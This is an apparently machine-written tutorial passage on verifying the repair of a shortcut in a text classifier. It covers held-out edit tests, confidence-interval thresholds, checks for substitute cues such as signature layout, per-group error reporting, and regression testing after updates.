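The investigator first repeats the edit test on emails that were not used to find or repair the shortcut, running both the old and the new filter on the same edited emails. If a language model wrote the balancing examples, the test edits should come from another source, because the repaired filter may have learned that model's style.

A small test can miss a large effect, so it is better to choose the largest tolerable effect beforehand, such as 0.03, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit. If the differences vary as much as they did among the six emails in the earlier example, about 130 emails are enough for an interval of ±0.02. The investigator should compare changes in the logit as well as in the probability, in case the repair has moved the filter's outputs closer to 0 or 1.

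The investigator next checks whether the new filter relies on another cue in place of "regards". The obvious candidates are cues that often appeared with it, such as "kind", the sender's address or the layout of the signature. The investigator edits each one separately, then all of them together in case they are redundant, and compares the effects in the old and new filters. If a cue has a larger effect after the repair, the new filter is probably using it as a partial replacement for "regards". The investigator also repeats the search for recurring features on the new filter, because the replacement may be a cue that nobody has listed.

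The classifier's owner should check errors in each group and report false alarms and misses separately. After one repair on CivilComments, the classifier missed more abuse, which average accuracy would not have shown. These figures are unreliable for small groups. In a group of 100 examples with 70% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±9 points, so the worst of 16 such groups may look bad partly by chance. The owner should therefore report each group's size and look at all the groups, since the repair may have changed which one is worst.

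Finally, the owner should save the edited pairs and rerun the tests after every update to the model, training data or preprocessing. A retrained last layer is fitted to one encoder's outputs, so a new encoder needs a new last layer and a new set of tests. The owner should withhold some of the pairs from the developers, because a team that keeps adjusting a filter until it passes the same 130 emails may fix only those emails. If an update fails the tests, the owner can go back to the previous version or send the affected emails elsewhere until the filter passes.
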